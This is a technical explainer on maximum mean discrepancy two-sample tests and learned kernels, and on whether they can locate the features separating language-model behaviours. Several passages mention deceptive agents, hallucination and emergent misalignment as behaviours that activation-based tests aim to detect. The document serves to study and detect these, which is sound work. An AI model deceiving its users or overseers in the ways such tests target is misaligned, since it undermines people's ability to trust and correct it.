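# Can learned-kernel two-sample tests locate the features that separate model behaviours?

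## What does a kernel two-sample test compare?

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same probability distribution. Biologists, for example, use such tests to compare gene measurements from healthy and cancerous tissue. Researchers have begun to apply them to large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. They record a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) under two conditions, such as evaluation and ordinary deployment, or honest and deceptive answers. They want to know whether the two sets of activations differ and, if so, in which features.

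A test can establish that two conditions differ (detection) without establishing which features differ (localisation), because many features in a neural network vary together.

Work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented answers as fact, illustrates the gap between detecting a difference and locating it. *H-Neurons* (2025) describes a linear classifier that predicts whether an answer is a hallucination from the activations of a model's neurons, its individual computing units. Training drives most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the neurons that keep a non-zero weight, usually fewer than one in a thousand, are called "H-Neurons". *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined selections of this kind in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with other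 features, and the selection changed somewhat when the analysis resampled the data. The selected neurons may well predict hallucination, but the classifier could plausibly have selected others and predicted about as well. *Variable Selection in Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Interpretable Distribution Comparison* (Mitsuzawa, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) treats localisation as a statistical problem separate from testing.

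### One vector for each sample

The tests work on vectors, one for each sample, and each coordinate is a representation feature, or feature for short. A feature may be a single neuron, as in the hallucination work, or one coordinate of a hidden state, the vector that a model passes from layer to layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). It may also be a measured property of the text, such as how often a given word occurs. Features may also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into a much longer list of numbers. Nearly all of these numbers are zero, and each tends to correspond to a concept that a person can recognise.

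A text of 500 tokens has 500 hidden states at every layer, and researchers have to choose how to combine them into one vector. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, study agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each step, then over the steps, and stack the averages from all layers, so that each agent run becomes one data point. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead feed a document to the model Llama 3.3 70B and keep the highest activation of each of 65,536 sparse-autoencoder features across the document.

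The choice of pooling limits what the test can detect, because no test can recover information that pooling removed. An average dilutes a feature that is active on one decisive word, while a maximum preserves it but discards how often it was active. In the set-up of Jiang and colleagues, the model that reads the document also need not be the model that wrote it. When it is not, the vectors describe the text, and a difference between two sets of vectors reflects a difference in what a model wrote, which may or may not reflect a difference in its internal state.

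### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two data points are. The Gaussian kernel, for single numbers, is

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far apart two values must be before they count as dissimilar. With a lengthscale of 1, identical values score 1, values one apart score 0.61, two apart 0.14 and three apart 0.01.

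Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, turned such scores into a distance between distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD. Call the distributions in the two conditions P and Q. If they are the same, a point from P resembles other points from P no more, on average, than it resembles points from Q. The squared MMD measures any departure from that balance:

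$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')-k(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[k(y,y')-k(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from P, and $y$ and $y'$ from Q. In practice nobody knows P and Q, so the averages run over the data, $m$ points from one condition and $n$ from the other:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{\sum_{i\neq i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})}{m(m-1)}+\frac{\sum_{j\neq j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})}{n(n-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)}{mn}$$

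The first two sums leave out each point's comparison with itself, which would always score 1 and push the estimate upwards. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. The drawback is that a single estimate can be negative, although a true squared distance cannot.

Suppose, for example, that one condition yields the values 0 and 1, the other yields 2 and 3, and the lengthscale is 1. The similarity within each sample is 0.61. The four pairs between the samples have similarities of 0.14, 0.01, 0.61 and 0.14, which average 0.22. The estimate is 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.22, or about 0.77.

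The kernel determines which differences an MMD test can detect. A polynomial kernel of degree two gives an MMD of zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so a Gaussian MMD test would find any difference given unlimited data, but it can miss differences in a finite sample.

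### From a distance to a test

The estimate of 0.77 has a maximum of 2 with this kernel. Even two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so a test needs a threshold. Two quantities describe how well the threshold works. The level is the chance of a false alarm when the distributions are the same, and researchers fix it in advance, usually at 5 per cent. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) defines power as the probability of correctly rejecting the hypothesis of no difference, for a particular pair of distributions and sample size.

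The usual way to set the threshold is a permutation test. If the conditions do not differ, every assignment of the condition labels to the same data was equally likely. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the original, that give a statistic at least as large as the original one. A p-value at or below the chosen level counts as a detection. Schrab (2025), in *A Unified View of Optimal Kernel Hypothesis Testing*, stresses that this procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at or below that level for samples of any size.

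The table covers all six possible assignments in the example. Each line stands for two assignments, because exchanging the two samples does not change the statistic.

| One sample | Other sample | Estimated squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0.77 |
| 0, 3 | 1, 2 | −0.12 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 3 | −0.64 |

The real assignment and its mirror image both give the largest value, so the p-value is 2/6, or 1/3. The test doesn't detect a difference even though the data separate the conditions perfectly in rank order, because with two points per condition the p-value can't fall below 1/3. With three points per condition the minimum is 2/20, or 0.10. With four it is 2/70, or about 0.03, so four is the smallest number of points per condition that can pass a 5 per cent threshold.

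Larger samples have far too many assignments to list, so researchers draw some at random, commonly 500 to 2,000. The number drawn sets a different lower limit on the p-value. *CondRelBench* (2026), a language-model benchmark, used an MMD permutation test to compare examples from the medical database PubMed, Reddit and a synthetic source, with each example represented by an embedding, a vector that summarises the text. All three pairs of sources had the same corrected p-value, 0.002997. This equals 3/1001, the value given by 1,000 random assignments and a correction for three comparisons when no assignment produces a statistic as large as the real one. The sources surely differ, but the identical p-values don't show whether one pair differs far more than another.

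A failure to detect a difference is harder to interpret. Gretton and colleagues show how to construct, for any sample size $m$, two distributions that no test can reliably tell apart. They draw $m^2$ points from P and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. Q differs from P, but a sample of $m$ points from Q has a better than 60 per cent chance of containing no repeats, and in that case it looks exactly like an ordinary sample from P. No test has good power against all differences at a fixed sample size, so "no difference found" means only that the test found no difference of the sort that this kernel, with this much data, was likely to detect.

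### What counts as independent

Shuffling individual data points is valid only if they are interchangeable when both samples come from the same distribution, and data from language models often violate this. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, uses 8,830 responses to only 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so by the audit's own estimate the 8,830 responses carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and its published confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

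One remedy is to make the cluster the unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all responses to them, then computes its statistics within clusters before computing them across clusters. Another remedy is to correct the standard errors for clustering, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for benchmark scores. This correction has no effect if scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, and makes the whole cluster count as one observation if they are perfectly correlated. The natural counterpart for a permutation test is to shuffle whole clusters when each cluster belongs to one condition.

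Five hundred hidden states from one answer count as one sample, or at best slightly more than one. Treating every token as a sample is a tempting mistake because it turns a few dozen answers into tens of thousands of data points. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) explains that shuffling sequential data, such as the tokens of a text, destroys the dependence between neighbouring values. The shuffled data then no longer resemble the real data even when there is no difference to detect, so the test gives more false alarms.

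### Where the samples differ, and in which features

The word "maximum" in the name of the MMD comes from an equivalent definition. Take all functions of a certain smoothness, and for each one compute its mean in the first condition minus its mean in the second. The MMD is the largest such gap, and the function that attains it is the witness function. Up to a constant factor, its estimated value at a point $t$ is the average similarity of $t$ to the first sample minus its average similarity to the second:

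$$\hat f(t)\propto\frac{1}{m}\sum_i k(x_i,t)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j k(y_j,t)$$

In the example, this gives 0.73 at the point 0, 0.43 at 1, −0.43 at 2 and −0.73 at 3. The function is high where the first sample is denser and low where the second is. It also reflects differences in shape. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances, and it dips at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass.

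For activation data, the witness function can identify the answers or agent runs most typical of one condition, so that a person can read them. But it gives one number for a whole vector and does not divide that number among the features. For the same reason, Mitsuzawa and colleagues separate the search for distinguishing data points from the search for distinguishing features.

To get at features, researchers give each feature a lengthscale of its own. The result is the automatic-relevance-determination kernel, or ARD kernel:

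$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{(x_d-y_d)^2}{2\ell_d^2}\right)$$

The sum runs over the $D$ features, and the ARD weight of feature $d$ is $1/\ell_d$. A large weight means that small differences in the feature already make two points dissimilar. A weight of zero removes the feature from the comparison. (Other notations are in use. Mitsuzawa and colleagues write the exponent with a weight $a_d$, a separate scale $\gamma_d$ and a division by $D$, which makes $1/\ell_d$ equal to $\sqrt{2/D}\,a_d/\gamma_d$.)

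The estimate depends heavily on the feature weights, as extending the example shows. If we add a second feature with the same two values in both conditions, the first sample becomes (0, 0) and (1, 5), and the second becomes (2, 0) and (3, 5). Only the first feature separates the conditions. With a weight of 1 on both features, the estimated squared MMD is −0.14, because the large gaps in the second feature outweigh the differences in the first. Lowering the second weight to 0.01 on the same data returns the estimate to 0.77.

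A researcher with thousands of features cannot set the weights by hand, and usually fits them to the data to make the test as powerful as possible. The fitted weights are not a reliable ranking of the features by importance, even though they look very much like one.

### Tests that compare language models by their outputs

MMD tests with fixed kernels are already used on language models, mostly to check what a company is selling. Many customers use a model through an API, an interface to a model that runs on someone else's servers, and cannot see whether the provider has altered it, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares completions from the API with those from a trusted copy. Each sample is a prompt and its completion. The kernel counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt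 have the same token, and is zero if the prompts differ.

This kernel is not characteristic. Gao and colleagues also tried one that is, which scores 1 for two identical completions and 0 otherwise. But a small sample of long completions may contain no identical pair, in which case every pair scores 0 and the test can't detect a difference. The cruder position count did better. With an average of ten samples per prompt, its median power was 77.4 per cent across a range of altered models, though it was much weaker against the mildest change in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. The method needs only samples, so it can be used on a provider that reveals nothing else, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*. But the test has no step for locating the differences it detects.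 To show how one provider differed, Gao and colleagues printed some completions side by side and observed that the provider's looked less varied.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models by which tools they choose. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model calls, 50 times for each of 20 scenarios. The kernel is 1 if two records show the same choice in the same scenario and 0 otherwise, so the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two models' tables of choice frequencies. The test shuffles labels only within scenarios. It distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and gave no false positives when comparing a model with itself.

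Some providers serve the right model but add their own instructions to the customer's prompt. Gao and colleagues' test rejected these honest providers in 67 per cent of cases, against 7 per cent for AgentProv. These rejections are not false alarms in the statistical sense, because the added instructions did change the distribution of the text. But the auditor wants to detect a substituted model, and the p-value does not distinguish that from an extra line in the prompt.

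AgentProv's statistic is a sum of one term per scenario, so an auditor can see which scenarios contributed most to a rejection. Wang and colleagues offer this breakdown only as a description. The permutation test gives a p-value for the total, not for individual scenarios.

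## How is the kernel learned, and how much power does that add?

Fitting a kernel means maximising some quantity, and the obvious choice is the power of the test. Power has no exact formula, but it has a good approximation for large samples. In *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016) used this approximation to derive the criterion that many learned-kernel tests have used since.

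### The power criterion

With $n$ samples from each condition, the estimated squared MMD scatters around zero if the conditions do not differ, and the scatter shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Multiplying the estimate by $n$ cancels this shrinkage, so the threshold $r$ that the multiplied statistic must exceed approaches a constant as the samples grow. For a 5 per cent level, $r$ is the 95th percentile of the multiplied statistic's values under shuffled labels.

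If the conditions do differ, the estimate scatters around the true value $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ in a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. To see what $\sigma$ measures, pair each sample $x_i$ from one condition with a sample $y_i$ from the other and define

$$H_{ij}=\big[k(x_i,x_j)-k(x_i,y_j)\big]+\big[k(y_i,y_j)-k(x_j,y_i)\big]$$

The average of $H_{ij}$ over all $i\neq j$ estimates the squared MMD, and the average over $j$ alone is pair $i$'s contribution. The quantity $\sigma$ is twice the standard deviation of these contributions, so it is large when some pairs contribute far more than others.

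The test detects the difference when $n\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2>r$. Subtracting the true value from both sides and dividing by the standard deviation turns this into a statement about a standard normal variable:

$$\Pr\left(n\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2>r\right)\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}-\frac{r}{\sqrt n\,\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose $\mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma=0.1$ and $r/\sigma=10$. With 100 samples per condition, the two terms are both 1, so the power is $\Phi(1-1)=0.50$. With 400 samples per condition, they are 2 and 0.5, so the power is $\Phi(2-0.5)=0.93$.

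The first term grows with $\sqrt n$ while the second shrinks, so in large samples the power depends almost entirely on the ratio

$$J=\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}$$

and the best kernel is the one with the highest $J$. In the example, a kernel that doubled $J$ to 0.2 without changing $r/\sigma$ would raise the power at 100 samples from 0.50 to 0.84. The original kernel would need about 260 samples per condition to do as well.

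The approximation is worst in small samples, where the second term still matters and depends on the kernel. Sutherland and colleagues proposed maximising the whole expression in that case. Liu and colleagues maximise only the ratio, as does most later work.

The MMD alone is an unreliable objective for choosing a kernel. Multiplying a kernel by ten multiplies the squared MMD by ten without changing the test, since $\sigma$ and $r$ grow by the same factor. Even among kernels on the same scale, the one with the largest MMD can have a large variance. Sutherland and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of 25 clusters, round in one condition and slightly elongated in the other. They drew 500 samples per condition, tried 30 lengthscales, and repeated this 100 times. The median heuristic, the usual rule of thumb, sets the lengthscale to the median distance between data points. It always chose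 too large a value here, because that distance reflects the gaps between clusters and the conditions differ only within clusters. Maximising the MMD often selected lengthscales with low power. Maximising the ratio never did, and it came close to the best power attainable with any of the 30 lengthscales.

### One weight per feature

In the same work, Sutherland and colleagues fitted ARD weights to the criterion and read them as showing where real and generated images differed. The generated images came from a generative adversarial network, in which an image generator is trained against a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. Human annotators correctly judged whether a handwritten digit was real or generated only 52.4 per cent of the time. Sutherland and colleagues first converted every pixel to pure black or white, because faint grey artefacts would have made the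 task trivial. They then fitted one weight for each of the 784 pixels, plus a shared lengthscale, on 2,000 samples.

In 100 tests on fresh samples, the fitted ARD kernel, which has a separate weight for each pixel, gave a p-value of 0.001 or less every time. A Gaussian kernel with a single fitted lengthscale for all pixels had a power of 57 per cent at the 1 per cent level, and one with its lengthscale set by the median heuristic had a power of 42 per cent.

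The large weights lay along the outer parts of the image and on a vertical line down the centre. The witness function, evaluated on individual images, suggested that the line appeared because the generator drew slightly too many slanted strokes and too few upright 1s. A check with digit classifiers found no sign that the proportions of the ten digits were wrong, so the generator was not producing too few 1s overall.

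A result like this would be useful to anyone trying to locate a difference between two behaviours of a language model. The map is plausible, and the witness function partly supports it. The experiment showed that the weights made a powerful test, but it could not show whether they had identified the right pixels, because nobody knew in advance which pixels differed.

### Deep kernels

An ARD kernel treats a gap of a given size in the same way wherever it occurs. That is a handicap when the conditions differ in one way in one region of the data and in another way elsewhere. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with nine clusters whose shapes change in a different direction in each cluster, so that no single set of lengthscales suits all nine. Their deep kernel compares points after a neural network has transformed them:

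$$k_\omega(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x),\phi_\omega(y))+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_\omega$ is the network, $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on its outputs and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the raw data. The factor $q$ prevents the network from making very distant inputs look alike. The number $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network maps different inputs to the same output. Training adjusts $\omega$, which consists of the network's parameters, the lengthscales of both Gaussian kernels and $\epsilon$.

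Training starts by setting part of the data aside, because a test on the data that chose the kernel would give too many false alarms. Each step of the loop then does the following:

1. It draws a batch of samples from both conditions.
2. It computes the estimated squared MMD and the estimated variance $\hat\sigma^2$ with the current kernel.
3. It divides the first by $\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\lambda}$, where the small constant $\lambda$ prevents division by a number close to zero.
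4. It changes $\omega$ slightly in the direction that increases this ratio.

After the training loop ends, the kernel stays fixed and an ordinary permutation test is run on the held-out data. Researchers have since applied deep kernels to the hidden states of deceptive agents.

Maximising an estimate can select a poor kernel if the estimate is too high for some kernels by chance. Liu and colleagues' convergence theorem limits this error for all kernels in a bounded set at once, provided that $\sigma$ is not too close to zero for any of them. With $D$ parameters and $n$ training samples, the largest error shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{D}/n^{1/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. If one kernel in the set is better than all the others, the kernel with the highest estimated ratio therefore converges to it as $n$ grows. The theorem also covers simpler choices, such as the lengthscale of a Gaussian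 kernel.

It does not guarantee that gradient steps will find the maximum. It also guarantees little at realistic sizes. With 4,000 parameters and 100 training samples, $\sqrt{D}/n^{1/3}$ is about 14, while the ratio being estimated may be 0.1.

The table gives the power that Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 at the 5 per cent significance level. The Higgs data are particle physics measurements that carry very little information about whether a collision produced a Higgs boson. The digits are either real handwriting or images from a generative network. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs collected to match the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset.

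| Comparison | Samples per condition | Deep kernel | Gaussian, fitted lengthscale | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs data, 4 features | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Higgs data, 4 features | 8,000 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Real and generated digits | 200 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Real and generated digits | 400 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

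(For the photographs, training used a further 1,000 images from each set.)

On the four-feature physics data, the network's advantage over the fitted Gaussian was tiny and not statistically significant. On images, the network added a great deal of power. The CIFAR-10.1 photographs are the most interesting case, because the people who collected them had tried to distinguish them from CIFAR-10 with a classifier and found no significant difference.

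### Classifiers are learned kernels too

The last column of the table comes from a popular alternative, which is to train a classifier on part of the data to tell the conditions apart and check whether its accuracy on the rest beats chance. Comparing the held-out accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, with 50 per cent is a two-sample test of this kind.

Liu and colleagues show that this procedure is an MMD test. Its kernel equals 1/4 when the classifier assigns both points to the first condition, and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the distance between the classifier's accuracy and one half, so an accuracy of 70 per cent gives an MMD of 0.2. Accuracy ignores the classifier's confidence, so a refinement compares the classifier's average score in the two conditions. This is also an MMD test, and its kernel is the product of the two points' scores.

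A classifier test still differs from a deep-kernel test in what it fixes during training. It learns one function and applies it unchanged to the test data, whereas a deep-kernel test fixes only a representation of the data and uses the test data to compute the witness function that separates the conditions. The training goals also differ, since classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer, which is only loosely related to the test's power.

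Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the kernel from that of the training goal by testing combinations of the two on four benchmarks. The accuracy test had an average power of 0.55 and the average-score test 0.66. Training the average-score test for power instead of cross-entropy raised this to 0.70. The more flexible deep kernel reached 0.76 when trained for power, 0.65 when trained to maximise the MMD alone, and 0.60 when trained with cross-entropy. It therefore beat the average-score classifier test only when trained for power.

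### Thousands of features, a few hundred samples

None of these benchmarks resembles the usual data from a language model, where a hidden state may have 4,000 coordinates and an experiment a few hundred independent samples. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explains why kernel tests can lose power as the number of features grows: the MMD shrinks towards zero while the error in its estimate stays the same. Because that error doesn't depend on the number of features, many people had believed that kernel tests cope well with such data.

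How fast it shrinks depends on what happens to the difference as features are added. If every new feature differs between the conditions, the problem becomes easier. Reddi and colleagues call a comparison fair if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, stays constant. For two Gaussian distributions with independent features this means, for instance, that one feature shifts and all the added ones are noise. If the shift is $\delta$, each of the $D$ features has variance $v$ and the kernel is Gaussian with lengthscale $\ell$, then for small shifts

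$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\ell^2\,(1+2v/\ell^2)^{D/2+1}}$$

With a shift of 1, a variance of 1, a lengthscale of 1 and 100 features, this comes to about $5\times10^{-25}$. The decline is slowest when the lengthscale grows with $\sqrt D$, as it does under the median heuristic. The value is then about 0.03 with 10 features and 0.0004 with 1,000. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, power fell with dimension at every lengthscale they tried.

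A rough calculation illustrates this for activations. Suppose there are 200 samples per condition and 4,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and a single feature shifts by 0.5. A test on that feature alone would detect the shift more than 99 per cent of the time. With so many features and a lengthscale set by the median heuristic, a Gaussian kernel does little more than compare the means of all features at once. The shift adds 0.25 to the sum of squared differences between means, but chance variation in that sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8D}/n$, or 0.89, where $D$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of samples per condition. The power is therefore about 9 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A 50 per cent chance of detection would require about 1,200 samples per condition, compared with 31 for the single-feature test.

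The opposite happens when a difference is spread over many features. If all 4,000 features shift by 0.05, the squared shifts add up to 10 and the overall test is practically certain to detect the difference, while a test on any one feature has a power of about 8 per cent. An experiment of ordinary size can therefore clearly show that two conditions differ even when no single feature differs detectably.

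Learned weights are supposed to rescue the first case by finding the feature that shifted. But the fitting needs data too. If half of the 200 samples go to training, the difference between two sample means has a standard error of 0.14. Among 3,999 features that did not shift, one or two will then show a difference of at least 0.5 by chance, and the fitted kernel has no way of distinguishing them from the real one. (Real activations are correlated, which changes the numbers but does not remove the difficulty.)

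Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, describe the general trade-off in dividing a small data set between training and testing. With too little training data the kernel overfits, and with too little test data even a good kernel lacks power. They therefore learn from related problems that have plenty of data. The more successful of their two methods fits a kernel to each related problem and uses the scarce data only to decide how to mix those kernels, so it estimates a handful of weights instead of a whole network. For activations, the related problems might be other pairs of conditions recorded in the same model.

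Unequal sample sizes also make the MMD estimate noisier, and they are common when one of the behaviours, such as deception, is rare. The derivations in Sutherland et al. and Liu et al. assume equal sizes. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (Zhong, Yang et al., 2026) gives the variance of the estimate for any sizes $m$ and $n$, and an unbiased way to estimate that variance. When the conditions do not differ, its formula makes the standard deviation almost exactly proportional to $1/m+1/n$. With 200 samples in each condition, that sum is 0.010. With 380 honest runs and 20 deceptive ones, it is 0.053, the same as with 38 of each. Collecting more honest runs soon stops helping, because even an unlimited number would only lower the sum to 0.050, half its value with 20 runs of each kind.

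### Newer tests

Since 2020, many competing tests have combined several kernels instead of relying on one. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025) noticed in *DUAL* that adding a second strong kernel may help less than adding a weaker one that responds to something else. Their test, MMD-DUAL, computes the MMD with each kernel and weights the results by the inverse of their covariance matrix, so that kernels which duplicate each other count for less. Training adjusts all the kernels together to maximise the combined statistic. After decorrelating the results, the test keeps only the components that have the same sign in the training and test data. If the two distributions are the same, it keeps each component about half the time.

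Zhou and colleagues compare the power of MMD-DUAL on clustered two-dimensional data with that of MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, two tests that combine kernels without training them. With 100 pairs of samples, MMD-DUAL reached 0.45, MMDAgg 0.27 and MMD-FUSE 0.35. With 200 pairs, the figures were 0.92, 0.76 and 0.86. With only 50 pairs, MMD-FUSE was slightly ahead of MMD-DUAL, at 0.15 against 0.13. The starting lengthscales of the kernels mattered more than the choice of test. When they were random instead of based on the distances in the data, MMD-DUAL's power at 200 pairs dropped from 0.92 to 0.59, so training did not make up for a poor start.

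*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a test that uses no kernel. It borrows from the diffusion models that generate images. The test adds noise to the data at many levels, until both conditions have the same Gaussian distribution. For each condition, it trains a network on half the data to recover the original from its noisy version. The paper proves that the two distributions are identical if and only if the ideal networks agree at any one noise level. The score for each held-out data point is the error of one network minus the error of the other, averaged over noise levels, and a permutation test compares the scores between conditions. The test has four variants, which differ in what the networks predict and in how the noise levels are weighted.

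The table shows power at the 5 per cent level. The sample size is the number of points per condition in each half of the data. MMDAgg, which needs no training, used both halves for testing. AutoTST is a test built on automated machine learning. In the image comparisons, one condition contains a single class (the digit 3, left lungs or sneakers), and in the other, a tenth of the images come from a similar class.

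| Comparison | Samples | Best path-based variant | AutoTST | MMDAgg | Gaussian, fitted lengthscale | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, 10 features | 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 200 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Lung scans | 200 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Shoes | 100 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The path-based column somewhat overstates the method's power, because the best variant changes from row to row and a user would have to choose one in advance. On the shoes, three of the four variants did worse than MMDAgg at some sample sizes. Even so, the gains are large, up to 33 percentage points over the strongest competing method.

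The last two columns reverse the 2020 ranking. English and colleagues found that the deep kernel had less power than a Gaussian with one fitted lengthscale in all three image comparisons and at every sample size they tried. MMDAgg, which involves no learning, had more power than both. This is probably because the networks had too little data for the task. They learned from at most 420 images per condition, and only a tenth of the images in one condition were of a different kind.

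Training was also erratic. On the Gaussian mixtures with 2,000 samples, the deep kernel had an average power of 0.31 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. The same procedure, applied to the same two distributions, must have produced some good kernels and some nearly useless ones. Data sets of a few hundred activation vectors are closer to these conditions than to the ones in which deep kernels did well.

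### What the criterion leaves out

English and colleagues present their scores as an aid to interpretation because they show which data points contribute most to a rejection, though not which features do. A deep kernel has no weight for each feature because its network mixes the features together. Of the learned kernels discussed here, only ARD kernels, which have one weight per feature, provide something that looks like a location, and the criterion $J$ sets those weights.

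The weights affect $J$ only through the kernel. If two features are exact copies of each other, the kernel depends on the sum of their squared weights, so weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.71 and 0.71 all produce the same kernel and the same $J$. The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when there is a single best choice. $J$ would be the same for all three choices even if only one of the features were related to the behaviour under study, because it has no term for identifying the right feature.

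The benchmarks share this limitation. In the Gaussian mixtures, the conditions differ only in the correlation between the first two of the ten features, so we know which features a test should pick out. But the power figures measure only how often each test rejected, whether or not it had picked out those two.

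## How does fitting to the data bias the results?

Fitting a kernel means searching for one that makes the two samples look different. Even if the conditions do not differ, some kernel will make the samples look different by chance. Using the same data to choose a kernel or feature and then test it therefore causes selection bias. The overall test gives too many false alarms, and the chosen features look more distinctive than they are. Good remedies exist for the overall test, but they don't correct the bias in claims about single features.

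### Why a tuned kernel gives false alarms

Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, explain the false alarms with a short calculation. Suppose the data can select any of several kernels. Let $A_i$ be the event that they select kernel $i$, which has the test statistic $\tau_i$ and the threshold $t_i$. If the conditions do not differ, the chance of a false alarm is

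$$\Pr(\text{reject})=\sum_i \Pr(\tau_i>t_i\mid A_i)\,\Pr(A_i)$$

This total is at most 5 per cent if every conditional probability in it is at most 5 per cent. But the usual threshold guarantees that $\Pr(\tau_i>t_i)$ is 5 per cent only for a kernel fixed in advance. Fitting to the data tends to select kernel $i$ when $\tau_i$ happens to be large, so the conditional probability is higher.

The effect is large even with a few kernels. If a researcher tries six kernels with independent statistics, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and reports the best, the false-alarm rate rises to $1-0.95^6$, or 26 per cent. If the fit can also combine the six statistics with any weights, the rate is 84 per cent, because the best combination equals the length of a vector of six standard normal variables, which usually exceeds 1.645, the 5 per cent threshold for one such variable. An ARD kernel on a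 hidden state has thousands of weights to adjust.

A permutation test does not remove this bias if it shuffles the labels without refitting the kernel. The kernel was fitted to the original labels, so the original statistic tends to be larger than the statistics from shuffled labels, even when the labels are unrelated to the data.

### Splitting the sample, or refitting every time

The usual remedy is sample splitting, which fits the kernel on one part of the data and tests on the other. The selection then depends only on the training part and the test statistic only on the test part, so if the parts are independent, conditioning on the selection doesn't change the statistic's distribution. A permutation test on the test part keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent for any sample size, however flexible the kernel.

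Splitting the data reduces the test's power. In the earlier example with a ratio $J$ of 0.1, a fixed kernel had a power of 0.50 with 100 samples per condition. With only 50 left for testing, its power drops to 0.24. A fitted kernel has to double $J$ to return to 0.50, so fitting improves power only if it more than doubles $J$.

There is no general rule for how much data to use for training. Kübler and colleagues tried several proportions. With a single kernel there was nothing to learn, so every sample used for training was wasted. With six kernels and two normal distributions that differed only in variance, the test missed the difference more often when it trained on 10 or 80 per cent of the data than when it trained on an intermediate share. The p-value also depends on how the samples are split between training and testing, so a researcher who tries several random splits and reports the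 best one reintroduces the bias.

Another remedy is to use all the data and refit the kernel after every shuffle of the labels. *MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) highlights a theorem showing that this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level, for any sample size and any number of random shuffles. The theorem covers any statistic, including the result of a long fitting procedure, provided that the researcher recomputes the whole statistic for each shuffle.

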